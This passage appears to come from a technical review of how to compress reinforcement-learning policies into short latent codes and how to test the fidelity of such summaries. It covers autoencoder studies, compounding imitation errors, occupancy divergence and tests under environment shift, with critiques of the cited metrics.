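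The long decimal passes all these tests perfectly because it can encode any network with the same architecture. Testing on unseen policies shows whether a decoder generalizes, but not whether the code is short, so it is most useful when combined with a limit on precision.

### Encoding trained networks

In *Agent Embeddings*, an early attempt to encode whole agents, Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2019) trained 74,000 small networks, each with 212 weights, to balance a pole on a cart. They then compressed each network's weights into 32 numbers using a *variational autoencoder*, which adds noise to its codes and keeps them close to a standard normal distribution. They trained the autoencoder to minimize errors in the weights, not in the actions.

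Chang and colleagues evaluated the model by generating 200 new networks from sampled codes and measuring how long each kept the pole balanced, with a maximum of 200 steps. Random actions keep it balanced for 22 steps on average. The training networks averaged 106.7 steps and the generated ones 136.7. But when they trained a separate model on only the best networks, which averaged 184.9 steps, the networks it generated averaged 116.4.

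These survival times don't measure fidelity to any particular network. Agents can also survive equally long while acting differently. Among sampled networks, pairs that lasted about 191 steps disagreed more in their outputs than pairs that lasted about 29 steps.

The researchers also found a possible sign of memorization. They deleted some of a network's weights, generated 200 candidates and kept the ten most similar. They counted a success if any of the ten had a survival time within five steps of the original's. This worked even after they deleted every weight, which they suggest may mean that the model had memorized the network. A chance match also seems possible, since any of ten candidates could succeed. The method failed on larger networks. A model trained on 10,000 networks that recognized handwritten digits, each with 21,840 weights and over 95% accuracy, generated no network with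 accuracy above 30%.

Li and colleagues encode behaviour instead of weights. Their encoder receives 32 unordered state-action pairs from one trajectory and returns a mean and a standard deviation for each of 32 numbers. The decoder receives the current state and a code drawn at random from the distribution these define. Small additional networks predict returns from the code. The training data came from about 500 policies for each simulated robot, including partly trained ones.

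A small sample of behaviour can easily miss rare situations. If the warehouse robot faces a person 1% of the time, a random sample of 32 moments has a 72% chance of including no person. The code then contains no direct evidence of whether this particular robot brakes for people.

Although the code has 32 dimensions, it may carry only a few bits. The paper gives an average standard deviation of about 0.8 and an average code length (distance from the origin) of 2 to 3. If all dimensions are equally noisy and the length refers to the means, the upper bound on the rate, with a standard normal distribution as the reference, is

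½ [32 × (0.8² − 1 − ln 0.8²) + 2²] ≈ 3.4 nats, or 4.9 bits,

for a length of 2, and 8.5 bits for a length of 3. This is a rough estimate, and it would be higher if a few dimensions had much less noise than the others. For comparison, identifying one of 500 policies takes about 9 bits.

The decoder is also small. Its layer sizes imply roughly 150,000 to 210,000 parameters, about as many as two or three of the original HalfCheetah networks, so it can't store 500 of them in full.

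| Summary of HalfCheetah policies | Dimensions | Bits in each code | Numbers stored in the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long decimal | 1 | 2.3 million | Almost none |
| Step number, 300 checkpoints | 1 | 8.2 | 21.6 million |
| Trained encoder and decoder, about 500 policies | 32 | Roughly 5 to 8.5 | Roughly 150,000 to 210,000 |

The trained model is the only one of the three that compresses the policies, and it has the most dimensions. Its fidelity is imperfect, but most of the decoded HalfCheetah policies earned returns within 10% of the originals.

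Li and colleagues don't describe the policies in that comparison as held out. They do report a test on unseen policies, but of returns rather than actions. With the encoder frozen, they fitted a linear regression to predict normalized returns from the code. The mean squared error was 0.029 for training policies and 0.201 for unseen ones. Normalized returns have a variance of 1, so the code explains about 97% of the variance for training policies and about 80% for unseen ones, assuming that the unseen policies vary about as much. The drop is substantial, but the code clearly generalizes to some extent. However, the HalfCheetah training set contained every fifth checkpoint, so if the unseen policies come from the checkpoints in between, some may be closely related to the training policies, and a completely new run would be a harder test.

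### Choosing k

The standard way to choose k is to train models with several values of k and plot their error on held-out policies against k. The error falls as long as additional dimensions capture real differences between policies. Then it levels off, or rises if the model starts to fit chance patterns in the training set.

Tenedini and colleagues did something similar, using the same autoencoder design for every k. But they measured performance recovery, which compares returns with those of the training policies rather than held-out ones. The table gives average recovery over three seeds in Mountain Car, for networks with about 1,000 parameters and a pool of 50,000 generated policies.

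| Task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the right-hand hilltop | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Keep a high speed | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Stay high on the slope | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Two dimensions are much better than one, but a third adds little. Recovery on the last task stays below half because few training policies drove high up the slope, and adding dimensions can't restore behaviour that is barely in the data. Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, argue that the original method of selecting policies often discarded rare policies with high returns.

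The right k also depends on which behaviour matters. In HalfCheetah, five dimensions gave a recovery of 1.63 on running forward but only 0.54 on front flips. With 16 dimensions, recovery on front flips rose to 1.20.

Another approach is to estimate the *intrinsic dimension* d, the number of independent ways in which a policy in the family can change slightly. If policies are spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional family, doubling the radius around one of them multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2ᵈ. The evaluator can therefore estimate d by counting neighbours within different distances. The estimate depends on the scale and the distance measure. It is also a poor measure of complexity. If a policy changes smoothly during training, its successive versions lie on a curve, which has intrinsic dimension 1 however complicated their behaviour is.

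Tenedini and colleagues conjecture that d depends on the environment and hardly at all on the size of the policy network, but their evidence is mixed. With k = 1, recovery on the speed task was at most 0.15 for networks with about 10 parameters, but between 0.68 and 0.79 for networks with about 100,000. They attribute the small networks' failures to unstable training when the code has too few dimensions.

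If the evaluator knows d, k = 2d + 1 is always large enough. Tenedini and colleagues cite a theorem that this many dimensions suffice to embed any d-dimensional *manifold*, a space that looks like ordinary d-dimensional space around every point. An embedding gives different policies different codes and is continuous in both directions, so small changes in the policy produce small changes in the code, and vice versa.

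The robots that differ only in direction show why d dimensions may be too few. Their policies form a circle, so d = 1. If the code is the angle, the policies at 359° and 1° are almost the same, but their codes are at opposite ends of the scale. Using two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, avoids this jump. The theorem allows three numbers, one more than this family needs.

The theorem doesn't guarantee readable coordinates, because any continuous and reversible distortion of an embedding is another embedding. If robots differ in their probabilities of turning, p, and braking, q, the code could be (p, q), but (p + q, p − q) would satisfy the theorem equally well. So would a more distorted code in which neither number tracks the probability of braking.

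How usable a code is depends on how it was trained. Li and colleagues searched their code space for HalfCheetah policies with a chosen forward return and a limit on energy use. Their full model, which also trains the codes to reflect differences in return, found a solution in 98% of 100 tasks, compared with 11% for an ordinary variational autoencoder and 62% for a version with ordered codes but no noise. These rates are based on the models' own predictions of return. When the researchers ran the resulting policies, those from the full model missed the target return by 11.7% on average, and those from the ordinary autoencoder by 40.8%.

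The theorem also does not guarantee that a decoder can be learned. It shows that a continuous decoder exists, but gradient descent may never find it. The theorem puts no limit on how sharply the decoder's output must change, or on how many example policies training requires.

### People as decoders

If a summary is meant for a person, the person is the decoder. A reader can't use a number with 690,000 decimal places or memorize 300 checkpoints, so the two extreme codes are useless here. But readers already have expectations about what an agent will do, which act like the information stored in a trained decoder. The evaluator therefore needs to know how well people predict the agent without the summary, and to test them on states the summary doesn't show.

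Lage and colleagues gave participants 12 example states in the HIV task or 24 in the grid task, then asked them to predict nine more actions. Computer decoders matched to the summaries scored 67% to 78% on the same HIV states and 78% to 100% on the grid states. Participants averaged at most 45% in the HIV task and 38% in the grid task with either type of summary.

Participants' accuracy varied widely with how they reasoned. In the HIV task, 78% described copying the action from similar examples. In the grid task, the 11 people (15%) who described copying predicted 27% of actions correctly, while the 20 (27%) who described working out what the agent was trying to reach predicted 66% correctly. These groups are small, but the gap suggests that an average over readers can hide very different levels of understanding. Some participants also thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen,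 although they had been told that it navigated only by tile colour.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested written explanations of agents in a simulated rescue mission. Twenty-nine participants watched part of a run, predicted the agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The main method fits a decision tree to the agent, then has a language model write an explanation from the path through the tree that led to the current action. With these explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 times as high as with no explanation, so someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 80% of the time.

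The odds were also 14 times as high as with explanations the language model wrote from sampled state-action pairs. Together, the two ratios suggest that the sample-based explanations were worse for readers than no explanation, though this comparison was not among the study's hypotheses.

The same study shows how a decoder's bias can inflate a score. In some situations, an agent that prioritizes rescue and one that prioritizes exploration act alike. Without the tree path, GPT-4 identified the rescuing agent's strategy in 60% to 70% of these cases but never the exploring agent's, because it treated every agent as trying to rescue people. With the path, it identified each strategy 90% of the time.

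Asking readers which explanation they find helpful is a poor substitute for testing their predictions. Participants had no significant preference between the tree-based and sample-based explanations, despite the large difference in accuracy. They preferred a human expert's explanations to the tree-based ones, although they did not predict significantly better with the expert's. Zhang and colleagues also found that participants couldn't reliably detect invented facts.

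Predicting the next action is only one test of understanding. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) asks people which robots can complete a task, which are most likely to, and whether one task must always come before another. Someone could predict most actions correctly and still get the order of the tasks wrong.

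## From matching single actions to matching whole trajectories

An agent's action affects which state it meets next, so a decoded policy that nearly always picks the right action can still end up somewhere the agent would never have gone. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out that this dependence violates the usual statistical learning assumption that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Their algorithm, DAgger, addresses this by training the imitating policy on states it reaches through its own actions.

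### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a decoded policy has an independent 1% chance of disagreeing with the agent at each step. The chance that a 100-step episode contains no disagreement is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 90% of episodes to contain no disagreement, the disagreement rate would have to fall to about 0.1% per step.

Real errors tend to cluster, which changes these figures a lot. If the warehouse robot faces a person 1% of the time and each encounter lasts ten steps, roughly nine in ten 100-step episodes contain no encounter. The two-symbol summary then matches every action in those episodes and is wrong for several steps in a row in the others, but agreement across all steps is still 99%.

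The damage also depends on what happens after an error. Most decoders learn from states the agent visits, so they may predict badly elsewhere. A robot that turns when it should have braked could face a shelf from an angle that never occurs in the log, where its next action is little better than a guess. The table shows two extremes for an error rate of 1%, one where the decoded policy returns to the agent's path a step later and one where it never returns and loses every remaining step.

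| Steps in the episode | Expected steps lost, immediate recovery | Expected steps lost, no recovery | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 1,000 |

### Two bounds and why they are loose

The last column is a standard result from imitation learning, the study of how to copy a policy from examples. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) credits it to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell. If the agent is deterministic, each step is worth at most one unit of reward and the error rate on the agent's own states is ε, then over H steps the copy loses at most about

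min(H, εH²).

The copy follows the agent's path exactly until it makes a mistake. The chance that it leaves the path is at most εH, whether or not the errors are independent, and once it has left, it can lose at most H units of reward. Its expected loss is therefore at most εH². As *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) stresses, the agent doesn't have to be good for this to hold, so the bound also applies to summaries of poor policies.

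Someone who knows nothing about the environment can't improve much on this bound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* notes that some three-state environments attain it, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no learning algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case. The bound is loose wherever mistakes are easy to correct, as the second column of the table shows. It also assumes that the available reward grows with episode length. If the total reward per episode is at most R, the bound is εHR, which grows only linearly with H.

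The quadratic bound concerns lost return, so it has the usual limits of return as a check on fidelity. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, bound the difference between the trajectories themselves. The probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π is

p(τ) = p(s₀) Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where P describes the environment's dynamics. Dividing the probability under one policy by the probability under another cancels the starting state and the dynamics, leaving only the action probabilities. The divergence between two distributions of trajectories is therefore at most

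H × maxₛ D(π(· | s) ‖ π̂(· | s)),

the number of steps times the divergence in the worst state. Metelli and colleagues prove this for the *Rényi divergences*, a family that includes the KL divergence as a special case, and themselves call the bound loose.

The exact KL divergence between trajectories is H times the *average* divergence per step over the states the agent visits. The bound replaces this average with the maximum, which can make it very loose. For example, the decoder that follows "not aisle" with a 90% chance of turning and a 10% chance of braking has an average divergence from the warehouse robot of 0.047 bits per step, or 4.7 bits over 100 steps. In front of a person the divergence is 3.322 bits, and the bound is computed as if the robot faced a person at every step, which gives 332 bits, about 70 times too high. The maximum also covers states that neither policy reaches.

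### Occupancy divergence

A more direct approach is to run both policies and compare their occupancies. *Occupancy divergence* is any measure of the difference between the two distributions. The KL divergence is one choice, but here too it can be infinite. The *total variation distance* avoids this:

TV = ½ Σₛ Σₐ |d(s, a) − d̂(s, a)|.

It ranges from 0 for identical occupancies to 1 for occupancies that don't overlap. The table gives its value for the two-symbol summary in two warehouses, one where turning leaves the person in the robot's path and one where turning takes the robot away from people.

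| State and action | Agent | Decoded policy, person stays in the path | Decoded policy, robot turns away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle, drive forward | 90% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| Junction, turn | 9% | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| Person, brake | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Person, turn | 0% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Total variation distance | – | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Agreement on the agent's own states is 99% in both warehouses, but the occupancy distance is five times as large in the warehouse where the mistake leads to more mistakes.

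Total variation distance also limits how much the two policies' returns can differ under any reward function. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policies' average rewards per step can't differ by more than the distance. Comparing returns on one task doesn't give this guarantee for other tasks.

The evaluator has to compare actions as well as states. Suppose a robot patrols a ring of aisles clockwise and the decoded policy patrols it anticlockwise. Both spend the same share of time in each aisle, so their state occupancies are identical if the state records only position. But they never choose the same action in the same place, so the distance between their state-action occupancies is 1.

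### Embedding trajectories

With camera images or continuous positions, the evaluator can't list every state. A *behavioural embedding* replaces the full occupancy with a short vector of averages over the policy's trajectories:

ψ(π) = E[φ(s, a)], with (s, a) drawn from the policy's occupancy,

where φ is a list of features such as speed, height or distance to the nearest person. The distance between ψ(π) and ψ(π̂) then measures how much behaviour the summary has lost. If φ has one entry for each state-action pair, the embedding is the occupancy itself. The policy vectors that Li, Rozada and Ribeiro use for steering build on the same idea of expected state-action features.

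An embedding can reveal only differences in the features it contains. Suppose φ records whether the robot is moving and whether it is turning. In the warehouse where turning takes the robot away from people, the agent and the decoded policy differ by one percentage point in how often they move and about half a point in how often they turn. Their embeddings are therefore almost the same, even though only one of them ever brakes for people.

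Averages over single moments also lose the order of events. If the order matters, the features can cover several consecutive steps. For example, the average size of the change in force from one step to the next would have clearly separated the decision tree that balanced a pole by switching rapidly between extreme forces from the smoother network.

### A guarantee for every policy

Most occupancy scores describe only the policies that the evaluator tested. Mutti, Del Col and Restelli (2022), in *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning*, seek a guarantee over an entire policy space, such as all the policies that one network architecture can represent. They compress the space into a finite set of K representative policies and encode each policy as the index of its closest representative, which takes at most log₂ K bits.

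The set is a *σ-compression* if every policy π in the space has a representative π′ with

D₂(d ‖ d′) = Σₛ Σₐ d(s, a)² / d′(s, a) ≤ σ,

where d and d′ are their state-action occupancies. D₂ is a Rényi divergence in exponential form. It equals 1 for identical occupancies and is infinite if the representative never does something that the original does.

Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Mutti and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a game. One player places K policies, and the other searches for the policy that those K cover worst. The first player then moves its nearest policy towards that one, and they repeat. Because the search may miss the true worst case, the algorithm then uses a linear program to calculate an upper limit on it. If the limit exceeds σ, the algorithm adds a policy to the set and starts again. The procedure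 requires a model of the environment's dynamics.

They tested it on River Swim, in which an agent swims up or down a chain of six states and upstream moves sometimes fail. With σ = 10, three policies covered every policy in the space, so the code takes less than 1.6 bits. Two would have been enough, but the upper limit was too loose to confirm this.

One of the three representatives swims down in the state furthest downstream and up in the other five. It probably stands in for policies that always swim down, since both kinds of policy spend most of their time at the bottom of the river. They choose the same action in only one of the six states, which would matter if the states were weighted equally, but the occupancy measure gives the other five little weight because the agent rarely reaches them. The difference is unimportant only for this river and these starting positions.

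A limit of 10 is also quite permissive. If a policy spends all its time on one state-action pair, its representative only has to spend 10% of its time there. If the warehouse robot brakes in front of a person on 1% of steps, and the representative keeps all other behaviour in the same relative proportions, the representative could brake as rarely as once in 90,000 steps. The guarantee covers the worst policy in the space, but it averages over behaviour within each policy, so it does little to protect rare actions.

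Mutti and colleagues also bound the return lost by choosing the best representative instead of the best policy in the full space. The loss is at most √(log σ) × R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward. In their River Swim task, the only reward is for swimming up in the last state, so no policy can earn more than R/(1 − γ). At σ = 10 the bound is about 1.5 times that maximum, which is larger than any possible loss. Even so, a learning algorithm restricted to the three representatives found the best of them in fewer than five iterations, while three policies spaced evenly through the original space gave much lower returns.

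### Compressing policies by matching actions

Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues start from a similar goal, that every policy should have a code whose decoded policy has nearly the same state-action occupancy as the original. Measuring this would require running a very large number of policies in the environment, so they compare actions instead. Their method has four steps, none of which uses a reward.

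1. Generate networks with random parameters. For Mountain Car, they made pools of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 deterministic policies, in three sizes with 17, 1,185 and 121,801 parameters.
2. Record each policy's actions in about 3,000 fixed states. A policy's *novelty* is its average distance from the 15 policies with the most similar actions. Keep the most novel 10% of the pool.
3. Train an autoencoder on the remaining policies, with layers of 25 and 10 neurons between the parameters and the k-number code.
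4. At each training step, choose 1,000 states and reduce the average squared difference between the actions of the original and decoded policies in those states.

Many parameter settings give the same behaviour, so the decoder may produce parameters quite different from the original policy's as long as the actions match. Tenedini and colleagues report that earlier methods that reconstructed the parameters themselves reached compression ratios of at most 19 to 1.

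They justify using actions with the bound of Metelli and colleagues, but their loss doesn't satisfy its conditions. The bound requires a small divergence in the worst state, while the loss is an average over sampled states, which can be small even if one state is badly wrong. The policies are also deterministic, and for continuous actions, any difference between two deterministic policies makes the KL divergence infinite, so the bound gives no information.

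The choice of states is another weakness. In Mountain Car, the states form a grid over position and speed, which is reasonable in two dimensions. In Hopper, the one-legged robot, they are random points in an 11-dimensional box of heights, angles and velocities. Many of these points probably never occur, so the autoencoder may use much of its capacity to match actions that neither policy would take.

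### What performance recovery measures

The main text of the paper by Tenedini and colleagues describes performance recovery only as a ratio of returns. The formula in the appendix is more specific:

recovery = (best decoded return − worst dataset return) / (best dataset return − worst dataset return).

The best decoded return comes from policies generated by sampling the code space, not from encoding and decoding particular policies. No step compares a policy with its own reconstruction.

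Recovery can be high even when fidelity is low. Suppose a dataset contains three policies with returns of 0, 50 and 100. A decoder that ignores its code and always produces the same policy, with a return of 120, has a recovery of 1.2 although it has lost all three. A decoder that copies the first two policies exactly but replaces the third with a copy of the first has a recovery of only 0.5.

A value above 1 means the best decoded policy earned more than every policy in the dataset. Either it is not a copy of any of them, or the difference is noise in the measured returns. Noise is a real possibility because the highest of thousands of noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. Tenedini and colleagues mention both generalization by the autoencoder and variance in the evaluation as explanations.

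Two dimensions may do better than one in Mountain Car partly because the researchers tested more codes. They tested 100 codes in one dimension, a 50 × 50 grid of 2,500 in two and a 17 × 17 × 17 grid of 4,913 in three. The best of 2,500 policies is likely to beat the best of 100 even if the two-dimensional code is no better. Sampling can't be the whole explanation, though, because the largest networks needed just 100 codes to reach 1.01 or 1.02 on the task of getting to the right-hand hilltop.

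Pool size also seems to affect the ratio. The table shows recovery on the height task, which rewards staying high on the slope.

| Network size and policies generated | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, 10,000 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Mid-sized, 50,000 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Mid-sized, 100,000 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Large, 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Large, 50,000 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
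| Large, 100,000 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Tenedini and colleagues find no meaningful effect of pool size overall, but in all six comparisons here, recovery is lower with 50,000 policies than with 10,000. A likely reason is that the best policy in a larger pool performs better, which raises the denominator. If so, the same decoder could score lower just because it was compared with the best policy from a larger pool. This reading is tentative because the averages cover only three seeds.

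In HalfCheetah, the researchers drew 10,000 random codes for each number of dimensions, so the sampling doesn't favour larger codes in the same way. The rise in front-flip recovery from 0.54 with five dimensions to 1.20 with 16 is therefore better evidence that more dimensions help, although the 95% intervals overlap slightly (0.29 to 0.86 and 0.80 to 1.63). However, a recovery of 1.20 doesn't show that a policy that flipped before encoding would flip in the same way, or at all, after decoding.

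This hardly matters for the paper's main purpose, which is finding good policies quickly. In seven of eight tasks in Mountain Car and Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, searching the code space was faster than every standard method Tenedini and colleagues tried. The search didn't always reach the best possible return, and it failed on the height task.

### Matching occupancies instead

Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues replaced the action comparisons in both the filter and the loss. Fraschini and colleagues generated 50,000 policies for each environment and kept the top 5%. Their filter scores policy i by

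H(dᵢ) + D(dᵢ ‖ d_pool),

where dᵢ is the policy's state occupancy, H is its entropy and d_pool is the average occupancy of the pool. The two terms add up to something simpler, the average of −log d_pool(s) over the states the policy visits. The score is therefore high for policies that spend their time where the others rarely go.

In a pool of robots that mostly behave like the original warehouse robot, a typical member scores 0.52 bits. One that faces people 5% of the time scores 0.76 bits, so the filter would favour it. The filter would not favour a robot that takes unusual actions in the usual states, unless those actions led it to new states.

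In the experiments, action novelty was generally unrelated to a policy's return, which explains why the action-based filter often discarded the few random policies that did well. The occupancy filter kept more of them. The action-based filter may therefore be partly responsible for the shortage of good examples that led to the poor results on the height task.

The new loss is the KL divergence between the state occupancy averaged over the original policies and that averaged over the decoded ones. Fraschini and colleagues dropped the requirement that each policy match its own reconstruction because they considered it too restrictive for learning a smooth code space.

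To compute the loss without running every decoded policy, they record 20 trajectories from each original policy and weight each trajectory by its total probability under the decoded policies divided by its total probability under the originals. The dynamics cancel in this ratio, as in the bound of Metelli and colleagues, so the weights depend only on action probabilities.

Such weights become unreliable over long episodes. Metelli and colleagues measure this with the *effective sample size*, the number of recorded trajectories divided by the exponential Rényi divergence between the two distributions. Suppose two policies add normally distributed noise to their actions, and their average actions differ at every step by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Over 1,000 steps the divergence is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so 100 trajectories give an effective sample size of about 0.005. Averaging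 over several policies can reduce the effect, but Fraschini and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator can have high variance. They also acknowledge that it is biased, because they record trajectories without action noise but calculate probabilities as if there had been noise. Their loss is practical for training, but an evaluator with access to the environment should run the decoded policies and measure their occupancies directly.

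The two methods differed most clearly in Hopper. Fraschini and colleagues tried every combination of filter and loss with a two-dimensional code, decoded a grid of points, and coloured each point by its return.

| Filter | Loss | Decoded Hopper policies |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Actions | Mostly low returns, no clear structure |
| Actions | Occupancy | Smoother structure, few high returns |
| Occupancy | Actions | High returns scattered through the space |
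| Occupancy | Occupancy | High returns grouped in coherent regions |

The researchers judged these maps by eye, from two random seeds. The later search results support the same conclusion. In Hopper, with codes of three, five and eight dimensions, searching the action-matched space failed, while searching the occupancy-matched space gave returns competitive with those of standard methods. When the task was to hop backwards, the occupancy-matched search found policies better than any in the training data. In Mountain Car and Reacher, the two kinds of code performed comparably.

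The failure in Hopper and the earlier paper's results can both be correct, even though the action-matched method had average recoveries between 1.20 and 3.83 on every Hopper task in that paper. The denominator of the recovery ratio depends on the best policy in the training data, and random networks rarely hop well. If the filter also removes the best of them, a decoded policy can score above 1 with only a modest return. The experiments also used policy pools of different sizes, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

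Matching occupancy still doesn't show that the code preserves individual policies. If the decoder swaps the behaviour of robots A and D in the earlier fleet of four, the fleet's pooled occupancy doesn't change, so a loss computed over the whole fleet is zero. But the decoded version of A drives on at junctions and in front of people, where A itself turns and brakes. Replacing all four with one average robot, which turns at half the junctions and brakes for half the people, also leaves the pooled occupancy unchanged if all the robots meet the same situations equally often.

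Fraschini and colleagues noticed a similar risk and trained on random batches of only five policies, which they found prevented the decoder from collapsing into an average policy. In principle, small batches are a strong constraint. If pooled occupancies matched exactly in every possible batch of five, each policy's occupancy would have to match too. (Two batches that share four members can both match only if the remaining two policies have the same error, and equal errors can add up to zero only if they are all zero.)

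In practice, training stops well short of an exact match, which makes the constraint much weaker. The filtered set contains 2,500 policies, so each appears in 0.2% of batches and contributes a fifth of the pooled occupancy in those batches. Even if the decoder failed completely to reproduce one policy, the average total variation distance across batches would rise by at most 0.0004. To certify a single policy, the evaluator has to encode and decode it, run both the original and the decoded policy, and compare their state-action occupancies.

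## Testing a summary in shifted and perturbed environments

A summary can match an agent in every state the agent visited and still be wrong about the others. Suppose a log omits ten states, and the agent has three possible actions in each. Then 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies agree with the log but differ in the missing states. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, defines two policies as behaviourally equivalent, within a tolerance ε, only relative to the probes used to compare them.

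Agreement can fall even if only the frequencies of familiar states change. If the warehouse hires more staff and the robot faces a person in 20% of states instead of 1%, the two-symbol summary's agreement drops from 99% to 80%. The table assumes that aisles and junctions keep their ten-to-one ratio.

| States with a person | Agreement | Baseline-corrected agreement | Agreement when the robot brakes |
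|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.90 | 0% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.63 | 0% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.27 | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |

An evaluator can calculate these figures without a new experiment, because the summary is as accurate within each situation as before. If A(s) is the agreement in situation s and μ′(s) is the situation's new frequency, the new score is Σₛ μ′(s) A(s). The calculation needs a separate score for each situation, which is another good reason to publish those scores.

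The formula doesn't work for states that were missing from the data. If these make up a share u of the states in the new environment, and agreement on the rest is A, total agreement can be anywhere from (1 − u)A to (1 − u)A + u. With A = 99% and u = 20%, the range is 79.2% to 99.2%, and only a test can narrow it.

### A test protocol

The test requires a copy of the original agent that the evaluator can query in new states. It has five steps.

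1. Freeze the agent, the encoder and the decoder. Refitting the summary to the new data would test how well the method adapts, not whether the existing summary still works.
2. Change one feature of the environment by several different amounts, including zero.
3. Query the original policy in each new state and compare its action with the decoded one. Actions from the old log won't do, because the agent may now act differently.
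4. Run the original and decoded policies from the same starting points and compare their occupancies.
5. Plot fidelity against the size of the change, with a new constant-guess baseline at each size.

| What changes | Example for the warehouse robot | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Start states | The robot starts in a rarely used aisle | Number of random steps before the test |
| Dynamics | A wet floor lengthens the braking distance | Percentage reduction in friction |
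| Observations | The camera image becomes noisy | Standard deviation of the noise |
| Goals | The delivery point moves | Distance moved |
| Opponents or other agents | A forklift driver cuts across the robot's path | No natural scale |

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it helps to change one feature at a time, because if several change at once, the evaluator can't tell which one caused a failure. Combinations are worth testing afterwards, since two changes that are harmless separately may cause a failure together. For Dmitruka and Freivalds' power-grid tree, an obvious first test is to vary the loads and keep the connections fixed.

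Witty and colleagues call a new state *off-policy* if the agent could reach it but normally doesn't. To produce such states, they let the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or let a person or another agent play for a while before handing over control. A state is *unreachable* if no policy could get there from the training start. Producing one requires changing the simulator, for example by moving an object before play begins.

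With a policy-level code, the evaluator can either keep the original code or have the frozen encoder compute a new one from the agent's behaviour in the shifted environment. Keeping the original code tests whether the summary predicts what the agent will do there, while computing a new one tests whether the encoder detects a change. Li and colleagues' encoder takes state-action pairs as input, so it allows both tests. Tenedini and colleagues' encoder takes the policy's parameters, which are frozen, so its code stays the same in any environment.

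Agents with memory also need a test that varies the memory while keeping the observation fixed. Galozy shows that a mixture of policies may not depend on internal information even when each policy does. For example, suppose one robot turns left after a delivery and right otherwise, while another does the reverse. An equal mixture turns left half the time whether or not it has made a delivery, so a decoder that averages the two robots would lose their dependence on memory.

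### Four possible outcomes

Comparing matched scenes, before and after a change, gives four outcomes.

| | The summary changes | The summary stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's behaviour changes** | Registered change | Missed change |
| **The agent's behaviour stays the same** | False alarm | Correct stability |

Suppose the engineer dims the lights, and the robot stops recognizing people and drives on. If the encoder still outputs "not aisle", the decoded action is "turn" before and after the dimming, so the summary misses the change. If new floor paint makes the encoder output "not aisle" in an open aisle while the robot drives on as usual, the summary gives a false alarm. A summary that never changes would be correctly stable whenever behaviour is constant, so the test also needs cases where behaviour changes.

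A summary can register a change in behaviour and still give the wrong action. When a person steps into an aisle, the robot switches from driving to braking and the code switches from "aisle" to "not aisle", but the decoded action is "turn". Fidelity therefore needs a separate score. The evaluator also has to decide how large a difference counts as a change. If the agent randomizes, the normal variation between repeated runs in the original environment is a sensible guide.

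In *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gui and colleagues describe language-model agents whose written reasoning drifts towards generic templates that depend little on the input. The drift occurs during training, not because the environment shifts, and entropy doesn't reveal it because the text still varies. The paper proposes splitting the variation into randomness for a given input and mutual information with the input. Entropy alone also wouldn't reveal that a warehouse robot was ignoring its camera and choosing actions at random with their usual frequencies.

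A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, especially when real changes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tests involve a change in behaviour. A monitor that catches nine of them and also flags 5% of the other tests will raise nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

### How agents change after small modifications

The experiments below, on Amidar, CoinRun and Go, tested agents without any latent summary. They show how much an agent's behaviour can change, but not whether a particular summary would capture the change.

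Witty and colleagues tested a deep Q-network that received screen images from Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in line segments on a board while avoiding five enemies. In one example, they filled in one segment before play began. This brought the agent closer to completing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. In broader tests, they filled in one to four of the 88 segments or moved the player's starting point. The agent then mostly stood still and often finished the episode without completing any segments.

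The modified levels were not much harder. New agents trained on them earned 77% of the normal reward with segments filled in and 90% with random starting points. With enemies removed, however, even a specially trained agent earned only 14%, so a low reward in that condition is hard to interpret. The original agent's value estimates did not reveal the failure, since they were always too high in off-policy and unreachable states. A summary built from those estimates would probably not have revealed it either.

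Training on more varied states helped. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much as the original agent, both when it took over from a human player and in all the modified levels. These results are from 2018 and concern one game and one family of networks, so they don't show how often newer agents fail in this way.

### Two goals that predict the same behaviour

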